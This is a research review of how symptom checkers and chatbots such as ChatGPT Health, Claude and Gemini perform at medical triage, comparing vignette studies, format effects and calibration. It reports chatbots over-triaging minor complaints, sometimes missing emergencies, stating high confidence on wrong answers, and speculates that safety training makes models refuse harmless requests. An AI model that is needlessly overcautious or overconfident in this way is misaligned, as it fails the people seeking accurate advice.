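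The results for each triage level are more informative than the totals, although they have most of the same problems. On average, the early language models correctly classified 67% of emergencies, about the same as laypeople, and 94% of non-emergency cases. They correctly classified only 11% of self-care cases, compared with 36% for laypeople and 42% for symptom checkers. The 11% figure comes from only two studies, but it suggests that these models recommended seeing a doctor for nearly all minor complaints.

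### Real patients

Basing vignettes on real mistakes can make them more realistic. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested one symptom checker on cases that had been reported to the authorities because the original triage was wrong. The tool's advice was accurate in 91% of them and safe in 94%. Few people report a needless hospital trip to the authorities, so most of these cases were presumably under-triaged the first time. A test on such cases favours a cautious tool and can't show how often it raises false alarms.

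Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024), in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, instead asked patients to enter their own symptoms. Vignette studies leave out this step, but a later randomised trial of people using chatbots also examined it. At a hospital in Baden, Switzerland, 2,543 adults seeking emergency care used a tablet to answer questions from a symptom checker called SMASS. The staff then treated them as usual.

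Three panels of doctors assessed the advice. One doctor from the first panel read the tool's summary of each patient's answers, without seeing its recommendation, and set a range of acceptable triage levels. If the recommendation fell below that range, two more doctors assessed the case. If both also thought the advice was not urgent enough, a panel of five read the hospital's discharge report as well and judged whether the advice could have endangered the patient's life or health.

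The first panel found under-triage in 210 patients (8.3%) and over-triage in 17.7%. The second panel confirmed under-triage in 50 patients. The five doctors on the last panel did not reach a consensus that any of these 50 had been in danger, though in four cases a majority thought so. Even counting those four, the upper limit of the estimated share of patients endangered was 0.36%, well under the 1% that Meer and colleagues had set as their safety criterion.

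These are good results, but the design made dangerous errors hard to find. If the first doctor wrongly accepted a recommendation, nobody else checked it. That doctor also relied on the tool's summary, so a patient who misunderstood a question could have misled both the tool and the doctor. The tool could under-triage relatively few patients, since it told 68% of them to get treatment immediately. Four in 2,543 is a share of all patients, and the study doesn't report how many were dangerously ill, so the share of emergencies that the tool missed is unknown.

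Meer and colleagues cite a German study of 378 emergency patients that found less reassuring results for a different symptom checker. The under-triage rate was 8.9%, close to the first Swiss panel's figure, but the researchers classed 5.3% of patients as potentially in danger and 57.1% as over-triaged. The tools may differ in quality, but part of the gap in dangerous cases is probably because the Swiss study required several doctors to agree and the German study did not.

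The Swiss study's lead author founded and runs the company that makes SMASS, although independent researchers collected and analysed the data. Only about 11% of the hospital's emergency patients during those months took part. The study recruited only in the daytime and excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment. All the participants had already decided to go to hospital, and the tool recommended self-care to only 77 of them, too few to show how safe that advice would be for people at home.

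## Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing it with vignettes, much as earlier teams had tested symptom checkers. In February, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged 52% of emergencies. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Ranji accepted the figure without question and advised patients not to use public chatbots for triage at all.

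The count is correct, but it comes from four vignettes about two illnesses. When another team gave the same four vignettes to six other models, under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on the format of the question and the answer.

### How the test worked

The Mount Sinai team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and medical history and another that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, making 60 vignettes in total. Three physicians independently assigned triage levels using published guidelines, and they agreed closely. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level, and the rest had two adjacent levels that both counted as correct.

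The researchers then varied four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether they were a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether there were barriers to care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives lack of insurance or transport as examples of barriers. These details combine into 16 versions of each vignette, so the 60 vignettes produced 960 answers, each in a new conversation.

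Every message ended with a forced-choice question. ChatGPT Health had to explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one category letter (A, B, C or D), and state its confidence as a percentage. It was told to use only the information provided and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report these results for the 30 vignettes with a single correct level:

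| Reference label | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | n/a |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | n/a | 51.6% |

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale and worst at the ends. It over-triaged 95.3% of the home-care cases when it had only symptoms and history, but 34.4% when it also had findings. Some of the extra caution without findings is understandable, because normal test results are a good reason to leave a patient at home. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room, but the table shows otherwise. About 35 of the 160 answers to C cases were over-triaged,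 and these must have recommended the emergency department because D is the only level above C.

The stated confidence did not help identify wrong answers. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the gap disappeared in comparisons between answers to the same vignette.

### The patients behind the headline

One of the two emergency patients is 36, has asthma and has been wheezing for 12 hours. Using a rescue inhaler four times has only partly helped. In the version with findings, the patient's oxygen is slightly low, their breathing test result is well below their personal best, and their blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 answers, and in 15 of 16 when it was given only the symptoms. Several of its explanations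 described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

The other patient is 23, has type 1 diabetes, and is thirsty and mildly nauseated. Blood tests show diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid caused by too little insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 5 of 16 answers when given the blood results and in none of 16 without them. Four of those five answers named DKA in the explanation but still recommended waiting for an appointment, although guidelines treat DKA as an emergency.

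Together these make 33 misses in 64 answers, or 51.6%, and 28 of the 33 came from the asthma patient. The miss rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for DKA, so "half of emergencies" describes neither illness well. The 16 variants of one vignette also aren't independent emergencies, so as evidence about emergencies in general, the sample is closer to two patients than to 64.

The definition of an emergency also kept the number small. For another 24 vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the stomach, either C or D was acceptable. ChatGPT Health gave acceptable advice in 99.5% of its answers to these vignettes, but none of those answers counted towards the emergency rate.

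### When a friend says it is nothing

Of the four details the researchers varied, only a remark from a friend or relative who minimised the symptoms had a statistically significant effect. Race, gender and barriers to care did not, though the study was too small to rule out important differences.

The effect appeared in the vignettes with two acceptable levels. ChatGPT Health's recommendation differed from its baseline answer in 32 of 240 cases with such a remark (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without one (3.3%), a fourfold increase. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which does not mean that the remark made a change 12 times as likely. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is higher because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios.

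According to the abstract, most changes were towards less urgent care. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that this was true of 21 of the 40 changes, barely more than half, and the 40 include the eight changes without a remark. Only 3 of the 480 answers to these vignettes were less urgent than the acceptable range. Among cases with a single correct level of C or D, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be chance. The remark made ChatGPT Health less consistent, but there is little sign that it made the advice more dangerous.

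Other models may be easier to sway. In a replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models all 16 variants of each symptom-only vignette, one on DKA and one on asthma. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for DKA in all eight variants without a bystander's minimising remark, but in only one of the eight with the remark. For asthma, the model recommended it in five of eight variants without the remark and two of eight with the remark. The numbers are small, but a bystander's opinion is weak evidence about someone with type 1 diabetes and symptoms of DKA, and it shouldn't reverse the advice.

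### What the reviewers objected to

The journal published the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies. One reviewer was concerned that a paper whose main claim was about missed emergencies had only four emergency vignettes. In reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers.

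Pooling the 128 answers with the original 64 would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend equally on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is the true rate. The researchers also ran the extra test on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main one, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is progressing. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) quotes the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, who attributed the failures to cases with an "element of time". This explanation is plausible for the asthma patient, but it is a broad conclusion to draw from two illnesses, and the model caught most of the DKA cases.

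The same reviewer thought that real patients would not write such prompts, and suggested letting the model answer freely and then sorting its answers into the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format, arguing that it made the results reproducible, but listed it as a limitation. In the second round, the reviewer pointed out that most of the variations hardly affected the answers, so the researchers had not really stress-tested the model 960 times.

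Another reviewer doubted that tidy vignettes could predict how the chatbot would handle real messages. The authors replied that the results were probably a lower bound on real error rates, because incomplete information was unlikely to improve performance. Their own emergency cases don't fit that argument well, since ChatGPT Health missed DKA only when it had the blood results. Real users can also supply missing details if the chatbot asks, but the test did not allow this.

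### Letters and free text

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that the exam-like format caused many of the errors. They first tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own, which language models had written under a physician's direction. The models chose the right level 63.6% of the time under restrictions like Mount Sinai's, and 70.1% of the time when the messages were written in a patient's style and the models could answer freely.

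For one asthma case, the researchers changed only the answer format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The title of an early version of the paper, which contained only this work, attributed triage failures to "evaluation format, not model capability."

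These scenarios differed from Mount Sinai's. The new DKA patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, which makes the emergency much easier to recognise. The researchers therefore gave the 60 original vignettes, without the variations, to six models in four formats. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

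| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With patient-style wording, the models scored better when they had to pick a letter than when they could write freely, the reverse of the earlier result. The original format produced the fewest missed emergencies, although the researchers had suspected it of causing the failures.

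Fraile Navarro and colleagues offer several explanations for the reversal. Their first scenarios had less detail, and one type of patient message left out measurements that the formal version included. The earlier comparison also changed both the model's background instructions and the answer format. Most importantly, someone has to convert a free-text answer into a letter before it can be scored. They now accept that their first study's framing, in which natural conversation corrects triage errors, doesn't hold in general.

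They also tried telling the models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition may be from how soon the patient needs care. GPT-5.3 Instant then reached 90.0%, up from 74.2% in free text, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. This was a single run, and the instruction also changed the answer options, so the results don't show which part made the difference.

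### Why "be seen today" counted as a miss

Two language models, acting as judges, converted the free-text answers into letters. Their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore any advice about what to do if things changed. For the symptom-only DKA patient, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges often scored this as C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", which counted as under-triage.

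The scale has no category between going to the emergency department now and an appointment within two days (C), so same-day advice has to go into a category that is either too urgent or too slow. Every free-text answer that a judge scored as under-triage on the four emergency vignettes was a C.

The model's advice was usually conditional. Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched 720 free-text answers for typical phrases and found that 60% made seeking more urgent care depend on missing information. In 37%, the model asked the patient at least one question. A real patient could reply with a glucose reading and get firmer advice, but the test ended after one answer.

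For someone with diabetes and a working meter, the advice to check first seems sound. It is less safe for someone who has run out of ketone strips, reads "get seen today" at ten in the evening and decides to wait until morning. Scoring every such answer as a failure is too harsh, but some people stop reading before they reach the conditions in the advice, so the answers shouldn't all count as successes either.

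To check the judges, the researchers gave a physician 24 answers, many chosen for their difficulty. The physician rated 20 of 23 as clinically safe. In 15 contested cases, the physician always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had literally recommended, but chose a triage level within Mount Sinai's acceptable range in only six. Much of the dispute is therefore between clinicians. The physician also thought the emergency department was not the only defensible answer for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences.

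This was the opinion of one physician, who is also an author of the replication. Three physicians used guidelines to assign Mount Sinai's labels, but they too were authors of the study that used the labels.

### What the replication leaves open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested general models through the interfaces that software developers use. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. According to Mount Sinai's study log, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than some of those in the replication. A lower miss rate could therefore reflect better models as well as a different format.

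The replication also used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, the one with a white man, no minimising remark and no barrier to care. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies (25%) in that variant, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the right comparison for their own figures. But that was also the only variant in which ChatGPT Health answered the symptom-only asthma case correctly. The 25% therefore probably understates ChatGPT Health's miss rate, though the 52% is also a poor guide to how often it misses emergencies in general.

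The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so they may have actually given different advice when they had to choose a letter. The replication can't separate this from a change in scoring. It has no follow-up turns and only one or two runs per model and vignette, and its main statistical tests don't account for the vignettes coming in related pairs. The paper reports all of these limitations.

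### Where the format effect arises inside a model

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) used the same 60 cases to study three small models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. The smaller of two Gemma 3 models scored 55.0% with letters and 71.7% in free text. The larger one scored higher with letters, at 81.7%, than in free text, at 71.7%. The third model, Qwen3-8B, also did slightly better with letters, but the difference could be due to chance.

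In 14 cases, the smaller Gemma chose "see a doctor in the next few weeks" when the right answer was 24–48 hours, even though its free-text answer was correct. Its accuracy rose to 69.8% when the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which option. Most of its apparent failure came from how the letters were originally paired with the options.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether a case's label included the emergency department. While the models processed the case description, the classifier scored between 0.95 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Just before the answer, it scored 0.80 to 0.88 for the Gemma models and about 0.5 for Qwen. Under the letter format, the internal features that respond to medical content were inactive at that point, and features that respond to the answer instructions dominated.

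Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues conclude that the format effect probably arises when a model selects its answer, and that the model processes the case in much the same way under both formats. The design partly guarantees this similarity, because the answer instructions come after the case and these models process text in order, so the instructions cannot affect how the case is processed. The classifier's score also fell by a similar amount in free text, so the loss of urgency information doesn't by itself explain why the formats differ. When the researchers directly altered format-related features in the smaller Gemma, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. The study narrows down where the cause might be but does not identify it.

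### OpenAI's response and later tests

OpenAI disputed the Mount Sinai study's relevance. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told DHInsights that it had built the tool for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions with more context, and told Pulse that it continuously updates the model.

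The objection about follow-up questions is reasonable, since the test forbade them, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have asked the right ones or that users would have answered. Triage was also a fair thing to test, even though OpenAI states that the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote its launch description, in which the tool helps to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician".

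Nobody appears to have published a retest of ChatGPT Health on these vignettes, although Mount Sinai said in February that it planned to evaluate updated versions. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported substantial gains for GPT-5.5 Instant, which the company had released to free users in May, and said the model was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI measured these gains on its own health evaluations, which use realistic conversations and physicians' grading criteria, and the results don't show how the model would handle the asthma patient. The product has also changed in other ways since Mount Sinai tested it in January. In July, OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

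*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is the closest later test, and it covers breathing problems in general. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged the case in 4.7% of its 150 answers to respiratory questions, and in 4 of the 50 (8%) that concerned high-risk cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8 of its 50 high-risk answers, and Grok 4.1 in 11. The 8% is not an update of Mount Sinai's 52%, because the cases were different and the models were general-purpose ones.

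### What survives the dispute

The share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses is still unknown, but the asthma result is hard to attribute to the format. Across all four formats, the six models in the replication recommended the emergency department for the symptom-only patient in 7 of 42 answers. Whether the other answers were mistakes depends partly on their wording. In free text, the models told the patient to be seen within hours, which is defensible. But ChatGPT Health chose "within 24–48 hours", which would let someone whose inhaler is barely working wait two days to see a doctor.

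The five DKA misses with blood results look like plain errors. All six models in the replication recommended the emergency department for that case in every format, so newer models may no longer make this error.

The finding that ChatGPT Health over-triaged home-care cases has drawn less debate. It is based on only eight vignettes from four scenarios, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that language models sent most people with minor complaints to a doctor. Most users don't have an emergency, so they may be more likely to encounter this error than a missed emergency.

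The replication did not examine ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which directs people with suicidal thoughts to a helpline. The Mount Sinai study found that the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes describing such thoughts, and in none of the 160 answers to the other ten. For one scenario, it appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette included no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results. The paper also describes the banner as more reliable for people at lower risk, but that is less certain, because it appeared in 17% of answers when the person had thought of a method and 20% when they had not. The banner's inconsistency is the more serious problem, and it has no obvious connection to whether the model answers with a letter or in free text.

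A better test of triage would let the chatbot ask questions, give it answers written in advance, and then score its final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work.

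## Do chatbots misjudge which cases are urgent, or draw the line in the wrong place?

A chatbot that keeps recommending the wrong triage level may rank patients badly (poor discrimination), or it may rank them correctly but put its cut-offs in the wrong places (poor calibration). An invented example shows why the difference matters:

| Case | Reference label | Model with poor ranking | Model with every cut-off one level too low |
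|---|---|---|---|
| A cold | Home care | 24–48 hours | Routine visit |
| Knee pain for a month | Routine visit | Routine visit | 24–48 hours |
| Pain on urinating and a mild fever | 24–48 hours | Emergency department | Emergency department |
| Sudden weakness in one arm | Emergency department | 24–48 hours | Emergency department |

The models are equally accurate, each getting one case in four right. But a reader could correct most of the errors in the last column by reading "24–48 hours" as "routine visit" and "routine visit" as "home care", and leaving "emergency department" unchanged. Three of the four cases would then be right. The fever would still be wrong, because the model gave it the same level as the weak arm.

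No rule of this kind gets more than two cases right for the model with poor ranking. That model rates a cold and a possible stroke as equally urgent, so any rule that sends the patient with the possible stroke to hospital also sends the patient with the cold. It needs better medical judgement, whereas the other model may only need a different instruction.

### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

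The psychiatric triage study by Weilnhammer and colleagues has the most direct evidence on which fault is more common. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, such as depression in a parent whose children depend on them. GPT-5.4 then wrote a vignette for each combination at four levels of urgency, and one of the psychiatrists checked all 112. Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes independently, and each vignette received five to eight ratings.

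Claude Opus 4.6 turned the vignettes into messages that a patient or relative might send. Each of 15 chatbots, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, then had to choose a level without asking questions. The messages contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words, so the task was much easier than answering "I feel dizzy. What should I do?"

| Reference label | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
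|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46.2% | 53.8% | n/a |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Emergency care now | 94.4% | n/a | 5.5% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.8% to 15.9%), partly because there were only 28 emergency vignettes. Two chatbots, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick, made 14 of the 23 errors, and seven made none.

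In 763 of the 786 errors, the chatbot recommended care that was too urgent. Most were wrong by only one level, which often meant an appointment sooner than necessary. But in about 200 of them, the chatbot recommended emergency care for someone who could have waited a day or two. The chatbots did worst on the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Guessing at random would have got 25% of these right, and four of the chatbots got none.

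In the emergency that chatbots missed most often, a person with severe panic disorder had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. Seven of the 15 chatbots recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours, giving weight to the absence of a suicide plan, psychosis or physical collapse. In most of the other misses, the chatbot also described the person's decline accurately, then often noted no suicidal intent or violence. This looks more like a ranking error than a misplaced cut-off, because the chatbots seem to have ranked a gradual decline as less urgent than a more familiar kind of crisis.

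The chatbots also had to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. They chose "high" in 95.6% of the available ratings, including those for all 23 missed emergencies, so the ratings could not have helped a user spot a dangerous answer.

The answer format doesn't seem to cause the excess caution. In a second test, Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the definitions of the four levels and asked the chatbots for one sentence of advice, which another language model then sorted into levels. Of these answers, 39.6% were too urgent and 1.4% were not urgent enough.

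### Did the chatbots rank the cases correctly?

Weilnhammer and colleagues first measured how well each chatbot's ordering of the cases matched the reference ordering, using Kendall's tau-b, a correlation that compares cases in pairs. It is 1 when the two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The chatbots scored within a narrow range, from 0.785 to 0.867, although their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. How well a chatbot ordered the cases had little to do with how often it chose the right level. But the cases may have been unusually easy to rank, because GPT-5.4 wrote each one to fit a particular level.

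The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each case has a position on a hidden scale of urgency, and three cut-offs divide the scale into four levels. The model fitted the answers much better when each chatbot had its own cut-offs than when they shared the same ones. Letting the chatbots also differ in how sharply they separated the levels barely improved the fit, so they differed from one another mainly in their cut-offs. This analysis can't detect a ranking mistake that all the chatbots make, such as treating a gradual collapse as less urgent than it is.

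The relabelling test is closest to the invented example. For each chatbot, the researchers found the most accurate rule for changing its urgency levels without reversing their order. They then applied the rule to the chatbot's answers to new messages that GPT-5.4 had written about the same vignettes. Average accuracy across the 13 chatbots still available rose from 51.4% to 68.2%. Every chatbot improved, and none caught fewer emergencies.

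Changing the labels thus removed about a third of the errors without changing how the chatbots judged the cases. Some of the remaining errors occurred because a chatbot had merged two levels into one, which no rule can undo, rather than because it ranked cases wrongly. The gain might be smaller on new patients, since the researchers chose the rules using these same 112 cases.

If chatbots rank cases about equally well and differ mainly in their cut-offs, those that miss fewer emergencies should also over-triage more. They did, with a correlation of −0.73 between the share of emergencies missed and the average excess in urgency. GPT-5.4 missed no emergencies, but its advice was on average 0.65 of a level too urgent. Qwen3 missed 8 of 28, and its advice was on average 0.37 of a level too urgent. Still, some chatbots did better than others on the two measures together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also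 missed none, with an average excess of 0.44, and Grok-4 missed 1 of 26, with an average excess of 0.27.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) looked for the same distinction in the Mount Sinai vignettes, which are mostly about physical illness. They asked six models, each at three reasoning settings, for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in separate conversations, what the patient should do. Comparing the two answers shows how high the probability had to be before a model recommended the emergency department.

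The four models that the paper compares most closely ranked cases very well. They gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. These emergencies came from the four vignettes on which ChatGPT Health had a 52% miss rate. On a larger set, which included textbook emergencies and borderline cases, the range was 88% to 94%.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models how bad a missed emergency was compared with a needless referral. The threshold formula converts a ratio of ten to one into a cut-off of 1 in 11, or about 9%. Most models moved in the right direction. GPT-5-mini, the model that ChatGPT Health reportedly used, caught about 50% more emergencies when the stated ratio was five or ten to one, without making more needless referrals.

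Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the reported under-triage came from an unstated preference against referring people, rather than from an inability to recognise emergencies. But a model that only lowers its cut-off for referral should normally also make more needless referrals. If GPT-5-mini caught extra emergencies without making more needless referrals, it must have made poor use of its own ranking of cases by risk in its original recommendations. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for ChatGPT Health, which caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. They suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have followed a single consistent rule.

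ChatGPT Health also recommended seeing a doctor in about two-thirds of the cases that called for care at home. Its cut-off for recommending an appointment was therefore too low, while its cut-off for recommending the emergency department was too high, at least for the asthma patient. A general preference against referral can't explain both errors. Yamin and colleagues divided cases only into emergencies and non-emergencies, so their analysis doesn't cover the cut-off for recommending an appointment.

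Stating the costs does not reliably fix the problem either. The two Claude models changed their recommendations less than the instructions implied they should, and some smaller models hardly changed theirs when they answered without reasoning first. When the researchers stated no costs, the cut-offs varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A company could therefore change how many people its chatbot tells to go to hospital just by adjusting how long the model reasons.

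### Why other tests found different errors

Different products can make different errors on the same cases. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave all 960 Mount Sinai prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches for medical evidence before answering. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, far fewer than ChatGPT Health. All of these errors came from the prompt versions with only symptoms and history, where the rate was 25%. But it over-triaged 68.0% of the home-care cases, slightly more than ChatGPT Health.

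On these vignettes, the two products seem to differ mainly in when they recommend the emergency department. Both are quick to recommend a doctor for minor complaints. OpenEvidence declined to choose a level in 65 answers, all about less urgent cases without test results, and Jia and colleagues left these out of the error rates. Declining may be reasonable when information is missing, but it makes OpenEvidence's error rates hard to compare with those of a chatbot that had to answer every time.

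The most alarming result comes from *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026), which tested gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, on cases written in Japanese. In every setting, at least 99.7% of its answers about six scenarios with red flags recommended less urgent care than the case needed. When the settings made its answers as consistent as possible, it usually advised self-care for a sudden severe headache, for a swollen face or lips with throat discomfort, and for bleeding that was hard to stop.

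This is probably largely because the model was instructed to behave as a layperson rather than a clinician, and to avoid diagnosis and treatment advice. Its answers may therefore be closer to predictions of what an ordinary person would do than to advice. Harada also set the acceptable range of actions for each case from the medical literature, without a panel of clinicians. The audit found no over-triage beyond those ranges, but for mild cases the range included everything up to a clinic appointment, which most other studies would have counted as over-triage.

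The same model erred in the opposite direction when it had different instructions. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave gpt-4o-mini definitions of four triage levels and 12 examples, then tested it on 300 real messages from a medical advice website. It under-triaged only 5.3% of the messages, the lowest rate in the study. It misclassified at least a quarter of them overall, so most of its errors must have been ratings that were too urgent. The two studies also used different languages and cases, so the instructions may not account for the whole reversal. Even so, the Japanese audit is not enough to conclude that gpt-4o-mini generally underestimates urgency.

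Changing the instructions can also reduce over-triage, though not for every model. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, tested ten ChatGPT models on 45 questions that people had posted on a website where doctors answer. Across all the instructions they tried, 88% of the wrong answers were too urgent. The models recognised only 13.4% of the self-care cases when simply asked for a triage level, but 29.8% when told to compare the case with typical ones, recall the usual decision and imagine carrying it out.

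For GPT-4.1, the new instruction produced 57 more correct answers about self-care cases and 20 fewer about cases that needed a non-urgent appointment. A higher cut-off for recommending a doctor would have roughly the same effect. GPT-5.2 gave almost no correct self-care advice with any of the instructions. The new instruction may also worsen advice about emergencies, but this study could not measure that because only two of its 45 cases were emergencies.

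In Zhou and Li's study, including 12 examples in the prompt raised the average score across six models, but including four barely changed it and lowered some models' scores. An instruction that corrects one chatbot's cut-offs may therefore do little to correct another's.

Triage levels in hospitals can depend on more than urgency. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared models with triage nurses on 16,107 adults who had walked into a German emergency department. The nurses used the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale whose less urgent levels depend partly on how many kinds of tests and treatments a patient will need. A model could be right about how soon someone needs care and still choose the wrong level because it expected a blood test the patient didn't need.

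The models' agreement with the nurses ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Large errors lower the score more than small ones, but the score doesn't show whether the models rated cases as too urgent or not urgent enough. Most models were overconfident, and the advice varied substantially between repeated runs in 23% of cases.

Only a step-by-step method came close to the top of that range. *Prompt for a) individual models and b) ensemble setting*, a set of instructions that appears to belong to this benchmark, has a model answer separate questions about lifesaving treatment, high-risk signs, the tests and treatments needed, and vital signs. A program then turns the answers into a level. Benning and colleagues had more success with this method than with any model that chose a level directly. Because the program applies the cut-offs, the model doesn't have to place them.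 But the method relies on measurements such as blood pressure and oxygen level, which someone at home often doesn't have.

### Why are chatbots so cautious?

Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that the text used to train chatbots may contain many accounts of people's mental health getting worse. This is plausible, and it resembles the older finding that web pages mention brain tumours far more often than their base rate justifies, but none of these studies tested it. Training text also can't easily explain why chatbots that presumably learned from much of the same internet place their cut-offs so differently.

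Developers could also add caution later, when they train a model to behave safely. Weilnhammer and colleagues point to research in which such training made models refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. They also mention media coverage of chatbots' effects on mental health, which could have made companies more careful. Kopka and Feufel likewise suspect built-in safety measures. They found that, given the plain request, GPT-5.1 recognised 16.9% of self-care cases and GPT-5.2 recognised 0.8%, both with reasoning. A change between two closely related versions fits this explanation, but it doesn't show what OpenAI changed or why.

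This explanation is also untested. Researchers could test it directly by giving the same cases to a model before and after its safety training, if the developer has released both versions. The psychiatric study made four comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same family. Overall accuracy rose in two, including by 25 percentage points for Gemini Pro, and fell in the other two, which doesn't suggest that newer chatbots are always more cautious.

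The psychiatric study directly examined only one proposed cause, disagreement among clinicians. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level 63.1% of the time on average, and a chatbot and a clinician agreed almost as often, 58.2% of the time. The clinicians disagreed more about the two middle levels, and when they agreed, they often chose a more urgent level than the one GPT-5.4 had aimed for.

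Some of the apparent over-triage therefore comes from the labels. On the 62 vignettes where at least three-quarters of the clinicians agreed, the over-triage rate was 36.1% against the original labels and 23.1% against the clinicians' own. But the chatbots' advice was still too urgent 71.1% of the time on the six vignettes that the clinicians thought could wait up to a week, though this figure is imprecise because there were so few.

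The clinicians' labels have weaknesses too. The study recorded only one of the 50 clinicians as a psychiatrist, although it had no specific specialty for 38 of them. The clinicians averaged less than two minutes per case, and a clinician in a hurry may also lean towards the safer answer.

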